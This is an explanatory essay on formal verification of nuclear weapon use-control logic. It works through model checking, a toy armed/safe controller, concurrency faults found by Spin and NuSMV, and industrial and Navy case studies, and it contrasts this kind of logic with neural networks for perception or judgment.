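# Why arming and use-control logic can be verified exhaustively and neural networks for perception or judgment cannot

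## What use-control logic does and what exhaustive verification means

Use control is the set of measures that permit authorized use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use. Some are procedures, such as the rule that nobody works on a weapon alone. Others are devices, some of which contain logic (circuits or software that take in signals, record what has happened so far, and determine whether the weapon may move one step closer to an armed state). Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods*, argue that mathematics can verify such logic exhaustively, meaning in every case that can arise and not just the cases someone thought to test. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone makes the same claim about neural networks that interpret images or judge situations.

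### Use control, safety and command

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) lists four ingredients of use control: design features, operational procedures, security and system safety rules. Its glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that the event will not occur. Use control as a whole therefore provides no certainty. Only the logic can be verified exhaustively, because guards and procedures can fail in ways that nobody can enumerate.

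The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) defines the two kinds of failure that matter. Deliberate unauthorized use includes theft as well as a detonation that the national authorities did not order. Denial of authorized use is any unauthorized act that would stop a weapon from working when the proper order comes. The department counts even the perception that a critical component is faulty as a possible effect of such an act.

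Nuclear safety is a neighboring field that deals with accidents such as fires, lightning strikes and plane crashes. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the chance of a weapon detonating before it receives its enabling signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a crash that shows why people wanted such limits. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs, and a single low-voltage switch kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) points out that a bomb that falls by accident meets essentially the same environment as one that a crew drops on purpose,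 which is why designers later added stronglinks, switches that respond only to a unique signal of human intent.

Use control has no comparable figures. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates serious concern with it to the late 1950s, when the United States was placing weapons in other NATO countries, and holds that its threat scenarios have no meaningful probabilities. This is because a thief, unlike a fire, might search for the weak point in a design. If one input sequence in a trillion would enable a weapon, an accident is very unlikely to produce it, but a patient adversary may look for it. This is much of the reason for checking every sequence.

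Finally, command and control means giving the order. In the United States, only the President can authorize nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that 204 separate ground, space and airborne systems support the decision. Much of this work is judgment. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* explains that an assessment that missiles or aircraft are attacking North America combines sensor data with a commander's judgment of whether the data are valid. Use-control logic checks only whether the proper authorization has arrived, not whether an attack is real or a strike is wise.

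### Always and never

American weapon designers summarize their requirements as "always" and "never". A nuclear weapon must always work when the President has authorized its use, and it must never detonate otherwise. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since leaving off the locks keeps a weapon ready and cutting its wires prevents unauthorized detonation. Meeting both in one device is difficult because every feature that blocks unauthorized use can also break and stop the weapon from working when its use is authorized. Weaver describes how the US Army resisted on these grounds in the late 1950s, when Sandia wanted to add sensing switches to missile warheads. Even in the 1970s and 1980s, safety improvements that engineers thought urgent could wait years or decades for approval and money.

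In practice, "always" and "never" are not equally strict requirements. Stevens reports that in the early 1950s a joint committee relaxed the reliability goal ("always") from about two failures in 100,000 uses to about one in 100. The limits on accidental detonation ("never") are ten thousand to ten million times tighter than the relaxed goal. Anyone verifying such a system will therefore care most about "never", which is also the harder requirement to check by testing.

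### From an order to an armed weapon

Public documents describe the path from order to weapon only in outline. Once the President has authorized use, the order goes out as a coded message. Crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines need a code from outside before they can launch, and bomber crews need one for their pre-arming circuit. The weapon system may also include a permissive action link, a device that blocks arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes such devices as requiring coded inputs to enable the pre-arming circuitry. Pre-arming configures the weapon so that arming, launch or release will start the sequence that leads to detonation. Arming readies the weapon so that a signal from the fuze will operate the firing system.

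Digital logic can sit at several points along this path. The Department of Energy's definition of critical equipment includes software that supports or inhibits arming, fuzing and firing, and its examples of digital technology include firmware, memory devices and programmable chips. Outsiders can get some idea of the scale of this logic from the test controllers that Sandia National Laboratories uses as stand-ins for research. Sandia's *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) describes each controller as one state machine, a program that is always in one of a set of defined conditions and moves between them as inputs arrive. The program runs on a single processor core and exchanges signals with sensors, actuators and a few communication lines.

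Allison Bawden of GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said in an interview that current weapons contain little information technology because their designs are fairly old. But GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) describes digital systems as increasingly part of the weapons themselves. Epifanovskaya (2022), in *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, gives two reasons for the change. Bombers such as the B-2 and the new B-21 communicate through digital interfaces, so the weapons they carry have to do the same. Software is also easier to correct. Changing a few lines of code can fix a problem on a processor, whereas the same fix in a custom-made circuit can take months.

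### Testing and exhaustive verification

Each test checks a system on one case, so any number of tests is still a sample. Whether that sample is good enough depends on how the system behaves between the tested cases. Morris Wright and colleagues consider testing and simulation sufficient for airflow or heat. Such quantities mostly change smoothly, so a part that survives at two temperatures will probably survive at those in between. In digital systems, however, a change in one bit can send a program down an entirely different path, so safe results on two inputs don't guarantee a safe result on a third that lies between them.

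Engineers also cannot test every combination of inputs. Epifanovskaya borrows the example of a program with four variables that can each take 2^32 values. Testing all 2^128 combinations at a thousand per second would take about 10^28 years. In a poster in *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues write that, for always/never requirements, testing can ensure that a device functions but cannot ensure the absence of failure.

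Exhaustive verification covers every behavior of a model, which is a mathematical description of what the logic stores, what inputs it accepts and how it responds. It can do this despite the number of combinations calculated above because it does not have to run them one at a time. For instance, if a controller only checks whether a code is right or wrong, billions of wrong codes all have the same effect, and a model can treat them as one case. The result holds for the model, and it carries over to the device only if the model leaves out nothing that matters. A chip half melted in a fire, for example, may behave in ways the model does not include.

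Model checking is the more automatic of the two main forms. A state is everything the controller remembers at one moment, and a transition is a step from one state to the next, caused by an input. In the simplest version, the model checker begins at the starting state, applies every permitted input, records each new state it reaches, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. It tests the requirement against all these states. If the requirement fails in any of them, the tool returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads to the violation. At Sandia, an analyst translates the written specification by hand into a state machine in the laboratory's own notation, part of the Q Framework toolset. The analysts then use NuSMV, an openly available model checker, and one of their own to show that the specification for a single device permits nothing that the specification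 for the whole system rules out.

Mathematical proof can establish the same kind of conclusion without a search. To show that something never happens, an engineer finds a condition that excludes it, shows that the condition is true in the starting state, and shows that no transition can make it false. The condition is then true in every reachable state, however many there are. Engineers write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. Sandia uses one named Coq to prove requirements about a component's specification and then to link the component's code to that specification. People have to supply much of the reasoning, so proof is slower than model checking, but there is some evidence that it reduces errors. Armstrong, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Dishwashers of Armageddon*, cite CompCert, a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions)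 whose developers built it in Coq. When other researchers tested C compilers with random programs, they found hundreds of errors in the mainstream ones and none in CompCert's core.

### The argument in four premises

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. These operations use adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. Training adjusts those numbers using example data, so the network's behavior comes from the data rather than from rules someone wrote.

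The case for verifying use-control logic, and for doubting that anyone could do the same with such a network, rests on four premises:

1. The states of the logic are few and discrete.
2. Engineers can list the inputs.
3. Engineers can state the forbidden outcome exactly.
4. The specification, the written statement of what the logic must and must not do, is complete.

Therefore, engineers can verify such logic exhaustively.

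Sandia's own writing both supports and complicates the premise that use-control logic has few states. Armstrong, Evans and colleagues liken their controllers to dishwashers, simple in function but with an unusually large set of strict requirements. According to the 2024 white paper, however, the billions of transistors in a modern device allow more digital states than there are particles in the observable universe. These claims are compatible only if "few" describes the logic and not the chip that runs it. Morris Wright and colleagues add that an arbitrary verification technique applied to an arbitrary design is bound to fail. Designers therefore have to keep the number of states small from the start, with verification in mind.

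Mahmood (2023) says in *Automated Reasoning Technologies Will Enable a Correct-by-Construction Approach to Systems Engineering* that requirements must specify how a system responds to any possible sequence or combination of inputs, and that covering only the expected environment is not sufficient. Mahmood's slides also show, perhaps unintentionally, that a formula can be exact and still not match the requirement it is meant to express. One sample requirement reads "Error and alarm shall not be indicated when power is removed," but the formula beside it forbids only the two signals together, so a device that showed an alarm alone with its power off would satisfy it. A model checker cannot determine whether a formula expresses what the engineers had in mind. Making the requirements complete is harder still, because a proof covers only what somebody thought to write down.

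Those who contrast such logic with neural networks say that the premises fail when the task is perception or judgment. A network that looks for missile launchers in satellite photographs must accept any picture the sensor can produce, and there are too many to check. Nor can anyone specify, pixel by pixel, what counts as a launcher. Developers rely instead on labeled examples and hope that future pictures will resemble them. The same problems arise in judging whether an attack is under way, the part of nuclear command where proposals to use AI raise the question most sharply. The premise about states, however, supports the contrast less than one might expect, because a trained network running on a digital computer is also a discrete machine, and one that classifies single images need not store anything from one picture to the next.

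## States, transitions and the search of every reachable state

Exhaustive verification of a controller starts from a finite transition system, a mathematical description with four parts:

- S, a finite set of states, each of which gives one value to every variable the controller stores
- s₀, the initial state
- I, a finite set of inputs
- δ, the transition function, which gives the next state δ(s, i) for every state s and input i

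Holzmann's *Explicit-State Model Checking* (2018) uses almost the same definition but lets a state have several possible successors, which is useful when parts of a system run at independent speeds.

A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it from s₀. A condition that is true in every reachable state is an invariant. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, and invariants are the simplest kind. *Model-Checking Safety Properties*, a tutorial for the specification language TLA+, defines a safety property as one that a finite sequence of states can disprove.

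### The search and why its answer is a proof

Written out step by step, a model checker's search for a state that violates a condition is as follows:

1. Put the initial state on a list of known states and in a queue of states to examine.
2. Take the first state from the queue and check the condition in it. If the condition is false, stop and report how the search got there.
3. Apply every input to that state. Add each resulting state that is not yet on the list to both the list and the queue, with a note of the state it came from.
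4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the queue is empty.

The tool uses the notes from step 3 to trace a bad state back to the initial one, and the path between them is the counterexample. The search processes states in the order they were added to the queue, so it reaches each one by a shortest route and no shorter counterexample exists.

The search must end because each state enters the queue only once. With |S| states and |I| inputs, the tool computes at most |S| × |I| transitions. Rybalchenko (2011), in *Reachability Algorithm And Its Correctness*, proves this for a similar algorithm by showing that each pass either adds something to the list or is the last. (A finite number can still be too large for any computer, a problem that researchers call state explosion.)

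When the search ends without a violation, the list contains every reachable state. It contains s₀, and the tool has applied every input to each state on the list and added any new state that resulted. Every sequence of inputs from s₀ therefore leads to a state on the list. Since the tool found no violation in any of these states, the condition holds after every possible sequence of inputs, including sequences far longer than anyone could test. Rybalchenko also proves the converse, that everything on the list is reachable, so a counterexample is always a real behavior of the model.

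Some tools weaken this guarantee slightly to save memory. TLC, the model checker that Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999) describe in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, keeps a 64-bit fingerprint of each known state instead of the state itself. If two states share a fingerprint, TLC skips one of them. For a million states with random fingerprints, the chance of any collision is about one in 37 million.

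### A toy controller with eight states

A hypothetical controller, not based on any real device, has four modes (Safe, Enabled, Armed and Locked) and one authorization bit, a stored 0 or 1 that records whether a good code has arrived. Four modes and two bit values make eight states. The controller starts in Safe with the bit at 0, written Safe/0, and accepts four inputs: good code, bad code, consent and reset.

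A good code moves the controller from Safe to Enabled and sets the bit to 1, while a bad code moves it from Safe to Locked. Consent moves it from Enabled to Armed. Reset moves it from Enabled or Armed back to Safe and sets the bit to 0. Every other combination of state and input leaves the state and the bit unchanged.

Without that last rule, δ would have no value for a case such as consent in Safe. Sandia's engineers deal with the same gap. In *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls*, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues (2017) turn an engineer's diagram into a single state machine, then give each state an explicit transition back to itself for all the inputs the diagram leaves out.

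The condition to check is that whenever the mode is Armed, the bit is 1. This is a crude version of "never arm unless authorized", and finding the right wording is a problem in its own right. The search starts with Safe/0, where a good code leads to Enabled/1 and a bad code to Locked/0. From Enabled/1, consent adds Armed/1 to the list, while reset leads back to Safe/0, which is already there. Neither Locked/0 nor Armed/1 leads anywhere new, so the search ends with four states:

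| State | Good code | Bad code | Consent | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe/0 | Enabled/1 | Locked/0 | no change | no change |
| Enabled/1 | no change | no change | Armed/1 | Safe/0 |
| Locked/0 | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Armed/1 | no change | no change | no change | Safe/0 |

These 16 pairs of state and input prove that the system can never be in Armed with the bit at 0, because none of them leads to a state outside the table and the table lists Armed only with the bit at 1. A tester who tried every sequence of ten inputs would need 1,048,576 runs and still could not be sure about sequences of eleven.

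No input sequence reaches the other four states (Safe/1, Enabled/0, Armed/0 and Locked/1). Armed/0 is the forbidden state, and the rules would allow consent in Enabled/0 to lead to it. The controller is safe only because nothing leads to Enabled/0. Enabled/0 satisfies the requirement "if Armed, then the bit is 1", but one more input can break it. To prove the requirement without a search, an engineer would therefore need a stronger condition that no transition can make false, such as "if Enabled or Armed, then the bit is 1".

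A real chip could still end up in Enabled/0 if radiation flipped the bit. Engineers can model such events as extra transitions. With a bit flip added, the search would report the toy controller as unsafe. Armstrong and colleagues did this for two small logic networks that each add two one-bit numbers over 20 time steps. They allowed any single bit error and used the model checker NuSMV to check every case. In one network an error at any step could corrupt the answer, while in the other only errors in the last five steps could.

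Engineers often build the model separately from the design, so *Leveraging Formal Methods and Fuzzing to Verify Security and Reliability Properties* (Ruthruff, Armstrong and colleagues, 2012) suggests also checking that the two are equivalent.

### A planted fault

Now suppose that a programmer gets one rule wrong. Reset in Enabled still clears the bit, but it leaves the mode as it was. The search returns this counterexample:

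1. A good code takes the controller from Safe/0 to Enabled/1.
2. Reset takes it to Enabled/0.
3. Consent takes it to Armed/0.

If someone enters a valid code and then cancels, the controller still arms when consent arrives. Six states are now reachable, the original four plus Enabled/0 and Armed/0. A test that applied reset and checked only the bit would pass, and so would a test of the normal path from Safe to Armed and back.

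Only this one of the 64 possible sequences of three inputs exposes the fault, but random testing would still find it quickly. If all four inputs are equally likely, one in three long runs reaches Armed/0 before a bad code permanently locks the controller. Exhaustive search has a much larger advantage when a failure depends on a long series of unlikely events.

### Sandia's two-zone alarm

Ruthruff and colleagues studied such a failure in a simplified alarm system, inspired by a flaw found during the design of a real one. Two sensors watch two zones and share one counter. When a sensor detects an intrusion, it reads the counter, adds one and writes the result back. The design was supposed to let only one sensor write to the counter at a time, but the flaw let the sensors interfere with each other. If one sensor writes between the other's read and write, the second write erases the first.

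The team had each sensor detect ten intrusions, which should give a count of 20, and compared two ways of finding how low the count could fall. The model checker Spin took a few minutes on one processor of a desktop workstation to find an ordering that ends with a count of 2. On the same machine, 10 million random simulations took about an hour and never produced a count below 9.

Pedersen and Welch (2017), in *Concurrency, Intuition and Formal Verification*, analyze a classroom puzzle with the same structure, and their solution shows how 20 can become 2:

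1. Sensor A reads 0 and pauses before writing.
2. Sensor B records nine intrusions, which brings the counter to 9.
3. Sensor A writes 1, erasing all nine.
4. Sensor B reads 1 for its tenth intrusion and pauses.
5. Sensor A records its other nine intrusions, which brings the counter to 10.
6. Sensor B writes 2.

The puzzle comes from the computer scientist Ben-Ari, who told students for a decade that the result must lie between 10 and 20, until one student got 9. Any value from 2 to 20 is possible. Pedersen and Welch also modeled the repair, a lock that stops either process from reading the counter until the other has finished writing. Their model checker showed that 20 is then the only possible result.

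### Why rare orderings escape sampling

In the simplest model of the alarm, each intrusion takes two steps, a read and a write, so each sensor takes 20 steps. *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2012) gives the number of ways to interleave n processes of k steps each as (nk)!/(k!)ⁿ. For two sensors, this is 137,846,528,820. Exactly eight of these orderings end with a count of 2, because only three things can vary in the six steps above: A's first read can come just before or after B's first read, A's second read can come just before or after B's tenth, and the two sensors can swap roles.

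A simulator that picks a sensor at random for each step would produce one of these eight about once in 69 billion runs. At Sandia's rate of 10 million runs an hour, the average wait would be more than nine months.

This kind of simulation is also more likely to produce some orderings than others. *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* gives a small example in which two sequences of the same length have probabilities of about 3% and 50%, although a uniform sampler would give each 10%. In the alarm, sensor A has about a one in a million chance of taking all its steps before sensor B starts. Each of the eight worst orderings has a chance of about one in 550 billion, because the sensors finish almost together, so nearly every step depends on another random choice.

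A model checker avoids these odds because different orderings often lead to the same state, and it has to continue the search from that state only once. If each sensor records one intrusion without interference, for example, the counter stands at 2 whichever sensor went first. A state of the simple model consists of how far each sensor has got, the value of the counter and the value each sensor last read. Each of these five variables can take at most 21 values, so there are at most 21⁵, or about 4.1 million, states, far fewer than the 138 billion orderings. The search can cover all of them, so it doesn't rely on chance to find the worst ordering.

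The alarm study is only limited evidence against testing, because the random simulations did expose the flaw. A count of 9 is already wrong, though it made the flaw look less serious than it was. Testing did worse in another experiment, in which Ruthruff and colleagues generated over 7,000 circuits that were each supposed to accept exactly one string of bits. Some wrongly accepted others as well. NuSMV correctly sorted every circuit into flawed or sound. The team then ran 1,000 random tests on each flawed 32-bit circuit, and none revealed a flaw. Such a circuit has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so if it wrongly accepts just one of them, 1,000 random tests have about a one in 4.3 million chance of finding it.

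Better sampling can improve the odds considerably. The worst ordering of the alarm needs only five switches between the sensors, while an ordering picked at random from all of them has 20 on average. *Variable and Thread Bounding* describes a method that tries orderings with few switches first. Only 65,742 orderings of the alarm have five switches or fewer, so this method would find the count of 2 in a small fraction of the runs that Sandia used for random simulation. *Fray* (2025), which presents a testing tool for Java programs, cites a comparison in which giving the processes random priorities was the most effective method and plain random choice came second. *REINS* (2026) had an AI agent choose the orderings by reasoning about what the program does.

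## Finite, small and tractable are different conditions

The argument's first premise is that use-control logic has few, discrete states. The toy controller fits this premise, since its eight states can be listed in a few lines. But industrial control logic that does comparable jobs can have more reachable states than any computer could list, and engineers still check it. Some specifications they check have infinitely many states. Whether a check is practical depends less on the number of states than on whether a person or program can find a short description of them.

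### State explosion

A controller that stores n yes/no variables can have up to 2ⁿ states, because each variable doubles the number of combinations. The toy controller uses two variables for its four modes and one for the authorization bit, so it can have up to 2³, or 8, states. Ten variables allow 1,024 states and 30 allow just over a billion. A tool that examined a million states per second would take 18 minutes to examine every state for 30 variables, 13 days for 40 and about 36,500 years for 60.

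Timers and numeric variables increase the number of states further. If a model advances in steps of a tenth of a second, a ten-second timer has about 100 possible values, so it multiplies the number of states by about as much as six or seven yes/no variables would.

These are upper limits, and the reachable states are often a small fraction of the total. According to Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer (1999), *Model Checking Complete Requirements Specifications Using Abstraction*, this is why tools that store states one at a time, such as Spin, sometimes do well on control systems. But even a small fraction of 2¹⁰⁰ states can be far too many to check.

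### Searching with sets of states

Symbolic model checking describes sets of states with formulas instead of listing each state. In the toy controller, the formula "the bit is 1 exactly when the mode is Enabled or Armed" picks out all four reachable states. A short formula can describe a very large set. In a system with 100 binary variables, the formula "the first variable is 0" describes about 6 × 10²⁹ states.

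The tool also needs a formula for the transitions, which relates the variables' values before a step to their values after it. Lahtinen (2016), in *Model Checking Large Nuclear Power Plant Safety System Designs*, describes a search that works like one that lists states individually, except that each round adds every state one step away from the current set at once. The search ends when the set contains a violation or stops growing.

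For the toy controller, the set grows from one state to three, then to four, and then stops growing. The search can also run backward, from the forbidden states to every state that could lead to them. It then starts with Armed/0, adds Enabled/0 and stops, because no other state leads to either. Safe/0 is not in this backward set, so the controller can never reach Armed/0. The states outside the backward set are exactly those that satisfy "if Enabled or Armed, then the bit is 1". An engineer would need this stronger condition for a proof without a search, but here the tool finds it automatically.

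Many symbolic tools store their formulas as binary decision diagrams. Each node tests one variable, and the variable's value determines which node comes next, until the path ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The tool merges identical parts of the diagram. For example, about 6 × 10²⁹ strings of 100 bits contain an even number of 1s, but the diagram for this set needs only 199 nodes, because it only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

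Irregular sets do not compress like this, and their diagrams can grow exponentially. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer compared the two approaches on a simplified reactor safety system that injects coolant when water pressure falls too low. Spin explored 459,084 states in 10 seconds. The symbolic model checker SMV took 309 seconds and about twice the memory because it handled the pressure, a whole number from 0 to 2,000, inefficiently.

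### Bounded checking and induction

Bounded model checking covers only the first k steps. The tool writes a formula, with a separate copy of the variables for each step, that can be true only if the requirement fails within those steps. A SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a counterexample. If there are none, the requirement holds for k steps, but it might still fail at step k + 1. The toy controller with the planted fault needs three inputs to reach Armed/0, so a check with a bound of two would miss the fault.

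In a finite system, a large enough bound on the number of steps gives a proof. The shortest path to a state never visits the same state twice, so seven steps are enough for any system with eight states. For a system with 10³⁰ states, a bound chosen this way would be too large to be useful.

K-induction turns bounded checks into proofs without such enormous bounds. It first checks that the requirement holds in the first k states of every run. It then checks that no sequence of k acceptable states, starting anywhere, can lead directly to a violation. With k = 1, the second check fails for the toy controller, because Enabled/0 is acceptable and consent leads from there to Armed/0. With k = 2, a counterexample would also need an acceptable state before Enabled/0. The only one is Enabled/0 itself, when an input changes nothing, and the tool can rule this out by requiring all the states in the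 sequence to be different. No counterexample then remains, which completes the proof.

Lahtinen credits induction-based methods with much of the recent improvement in what model checkers can handle. One of these methods, property-directed reachability, builds up a condition that every step of the system preserves.

### State counts from real control logic

Outsiders cannot see how many states fielded use-control logic has, but the nuclear power industry offers a public comparison. Engineers at the Finnish research center VTT have checked the logic of reactor protection and control systems since 2008. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen 2021; I&C means instrumentation and control) reports that they had found 66 confirmed design faults by 2020. In 22 of these, the system could act when it was not supposed to, which corresponds to a "never" failure in a weapon. Most of the designs had already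 been through testing or other conventional checks.

Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, a catalogue last updated in May 2026, describes 22 faults in instrumentation and control (I&C) logic from real industrial projects. Engineers draw this logic as a diagram of function blocks that each do one small job, such as combining two signals, remembering a value or waiting for a set time. The table below pairs some of the catalogue's state counts with the times the model checker NuSMV took to find the same faults on a laptop processor. The times are from Pakonen's *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking* (2021).

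| Function blocks | Reachable states | Time to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,940 | 0.17 s |
| 17 | 1.4 × 10⁶ | 0.38 s |
| 19 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 14 s |
| 60 | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 8.6 s |
| 118 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 s |
| 156 | 3.3 × 10³⁸ | 5.1 s |

The model with 156 blocks has about 10²¹ times as many states as the one with 19, yet NuSMV checked it in about a third of the time. The smaller model compares several numerical measurements, which probably explains both its large number of states and its long run time. Pakonen concludes that the number of reachable states alone does not adequately measure how hard a model is to check.

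The largest count in the catalogue is about 2.6 × 10⁶¹ states, as many as 204 yes/no variables can produce, for a model with 152 blocks. Pakonen used bounded checking to find a fault in which the output switches on and off repeatedly if an operator holds down a command to close after the process has already reached its low limit. The same method also revealed a fault in a railway controller with 784 blocks. That failure takes four steps, including one in which the controller goes offline and a worker moves the track by hand. Bounded checking suits faults like these because they occur within a few steps of the start, however many states come after them.

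The catalogue is weaker evidence that engineers can prove such logic free of faults. It lists only cases where a requirement failed, and the times are how long it took to find a single violation. A proof must cover every reachable state. If a bounded check had found no violation in the model with 2.6 × 10⁶¹ states, it would still have left almost all of those states unexamined.

Lahtinen's dissertation develops a method for proving that a system meets a requirement. It starts with a rough model, in which simplified modules can do everything the real ones can and more. If a requirement holds for the rough model, it also holds for the real one. If it fails, the method checks whether the real model fails too and, if not, restores some of the missing detail and tries again. In most test cases, it produced proofs faster than the standard methods.

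Better methods can also make a model tractable without changing its size. Models that included hardware failures used to require too much computation to check. Buzhinsky and Pakonen (2019), in *Model-Checking Detailed Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Power Plant Safety Functions*, made them manageable by leaving out components that could not affect the requirement and by using the symmetry between redundant subsystems. If four subsystems are identical, for example, a failure in one can represent a failure in any of them. Pakonen's dissertation, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics*, reports that newer techniques have exposed design errors in models that earlier techniques could not check.

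### The Weapons Control Panel

The best-documented example from a weapon system comes from the US Naval Research Laboratory. In *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (1998), Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues examined a contractor's draft specification for a Weapons Control Panel, which operators of an American military system use to monitor weapons and prepare them for launch. The researchers do not name the system or say whether its weapons are nuclear. Program officials expected the software to be about 15,000 lines long. Mistakes in it could release a weapon too early, damage one or injure an operator.

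The specification described 258 variables: 108 inputs, 90 outputs and 60 internal ones. Some were real numbers, such as pressures, so the number of states was infinite. It also listed six safety requirements. The team first checked the requirement that the launcher's vent valve may open only when the difference in pressure between weapon and launcher is within safe limits, which means that at least one of two pressure sensors must read between 7.7 and 15.3.

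The team translated the specification into a notation that gives each variable its own table. Removing duplicates and merging related signals reduced the number of variables to 233. A tool then started with the three variables in the requirement (the valve command and the two sensor readings) and added every variable they depend on, directly or indirectly, for a total of 55. None of the other 178 can affect the valve command or the sensor readings, so leaving them out cannot hide a violation or create a false one.

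Five of the 55 variables were still real numbers. The team's next step relied on how the specification uses them. Apart from one exception, it only copies them or compares them with fixed numbers. For one of the two sensors, six such numbers matter:

- 1.8 and 21.0, because the software treats a sensor as failed if it reads below the first or above the second
- 9.2 and 14.8, because they control a stored signal for pressurizing the launcher
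- 7.7 and 15.3, because the safety requirement mentions them

Six numbers divide the range of readings into seven intervals. The team replaced each exact reading with the interval it falls in. Readings of 10.0 and 14.0 both become "between 9.2 and 14.8". If the team did the same for the other sensor, the two readings would have 49 combinations instead of infinitely many.

This replacement preserves the requirement because every comparison in the specification has the same result for any two readings in the same interval. Suppose the original and reduced models agree on everything except the exact readings. When a new reading arrives in the original, the reduced model can move to the interval that contains it. Every comparison then has the same result in both models, so they make the same next move and still agree. Since they also agree at the start, every run of the original has a matching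 run in the reduced model. The safe limits of 7.7 and 15.3 are boundaries between intervals, so if a run of the original breaks the requirement, its matching run does too. If a complete search of the reduced model finds no violation, the original has none.

This argument depends on the choice of boundaries. If the team had left out 15.3, a single interval would have run from 14.8 to 21.0, and the model could not have distinguished 15.0, which is safe, from 18.0, which is not.

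The exception was a yes/no variable that depends on the difference between the two readings. Knowing which interval each reading lies in does not determine their difference, because readings of 10.0 and 14.0 lie in the same interval, and so do readings of 12.0 and 12.1. The team therefore let this variable take either value at any time. The real value is always one of the two, so the reduced model still includes everything the original can do. But it may also do things the original cannot, so some of its counterexamples could be false alarms.

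Spin found a violation in less than 30 seconds and produced a counterexample of five input events. To translate it back to the full specification, the team used an actual reading, 18.0, wherever the reduced model had "between 15.3 and 21.0", and ran the same events through a simulator of that specification. When the sensor on the vent valve failed while both pressure readings were in a dangerous range, the specification allowed the software to open the valve. Safety engineers who knew the system confirmed that the violation was real. The exercise, including the translation and the correction of other errors, took slightly more than one person-week.

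The simulator independently confirmed the fault that the study found, so the argument about intervals was not strictly necessary there. The argument matters when a search finds nothing. Heitmeyer and colleagues considered model checking more useful for finding errors in large specifications than for proving that there are none.

Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer, from the same laboratory, proved a smaller case. They checked a simplified version of the rules under which a Navy attack aircraft's software may release a bomb. Their first version of the requirement, that the aircraft should not drop a bomb unless the pilot has pressed a release button, was false for the specification, so they reworded it. Spin and SMV both ran out of memory on the full specification, but after unneeded detail was removed, Spin verified the requirement in two seconds by searching 148,354 states. Their computer had only 130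 megabytes of memory, so a modern one might manage the full version. Still, the example is similar in kind to use control, and the tools produced a proof on that computer only after this abstraction.

An abstraction can also introduce errors. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer cite the developers of another model checker, Murphi, who found that genuine design errors were very rare, while mistakes in translating the design into a model were frequent. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer made some subtle mistakes themselves when they translated specifications for SMV by hand, and noticed them only because Spin, for which they used an automatic translation, gave different results.

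### Proofs for infinite systems

A finite number of states is neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to be checkable in practice. A system with any number of states, even an infinite number, can be proved to meet a requirement without a search if there is a condition that implies the requirement, is true at the start and stays true after every transition.

Suppose the toy controller also keeps two counts with no upper limit, one of the good codes it has accepted and one of the times it has armed. Someone can enter a code, arm and reset as often as they like, so the controller now has infinitely many reachable states and the search from the previous section would never end. The controller must never arm more times than it has accepted a good code.

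The requirement alone cannot serve as the condition, because a transition can make it false. If the controller were in Enabled with the two counts equal, consent would push the number of armings above the number of codes. The proof works with the slightly stronger condition that armings never outnumber codes and are strictly fewer in Enabled. Both counts start at zero in Safe, so the condition is true at the start. A good code in Safe adds one to the number of codes, which makes armings strictly fewer as the controller enters Enabled. Consent then adds one arming, which at most makes the counts equal. Reset and bad codes change neither count, and neither leads to Enabled. This short argument therefore covers infinitely many states.

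The condition still has to be found. Tools such as property-directed reachability can often find it for finite models, but no method can work for every program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Stopping can be treated as the forbidden state, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it will reach a forbidden state. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable. Turing's result concerns programs with unlimited memory and rules out only a method that always works, so engineers can still prove things about a particular program, as the example with the counts shows. For a device with finite memory, a complete search would always give an answer in principle, but it might take billions of years.

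Heitmeyer and colleagues recommend using model checking first, because it takes little effort and finds simple errors quickly, and then theorem proving, because it can reason about an arbitrary value without dividing the values into intervals.

The argument therefore holds even if use-control logic has many states, provided that they fall into a manageable number of groups within which the differences do not matter to the requirement, or that someone can find a condition that implies the requirement and that every transition preserves. Designers can make both more likely. The Weapons Control Panel was manageable because its software mostly compared each pressure with a handful of fixed numbers. A single subtraction made the intervals inexact, and logic that did arithmetic on many readings at once would give an engineer far fewer ways to simplify the analysis.

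## Inputs that can be listed

A search of every reachable state is only as complete as the list of inputs it applies. Computer scientists call this list the input alphabet and its members symbols. The toy controller's alphabet has four symbols: good code, bad code, consent and reset. Searching with only these symbols requires a strong assumption about the physical world, that anything able to affect the controller reaches it as one of the four.

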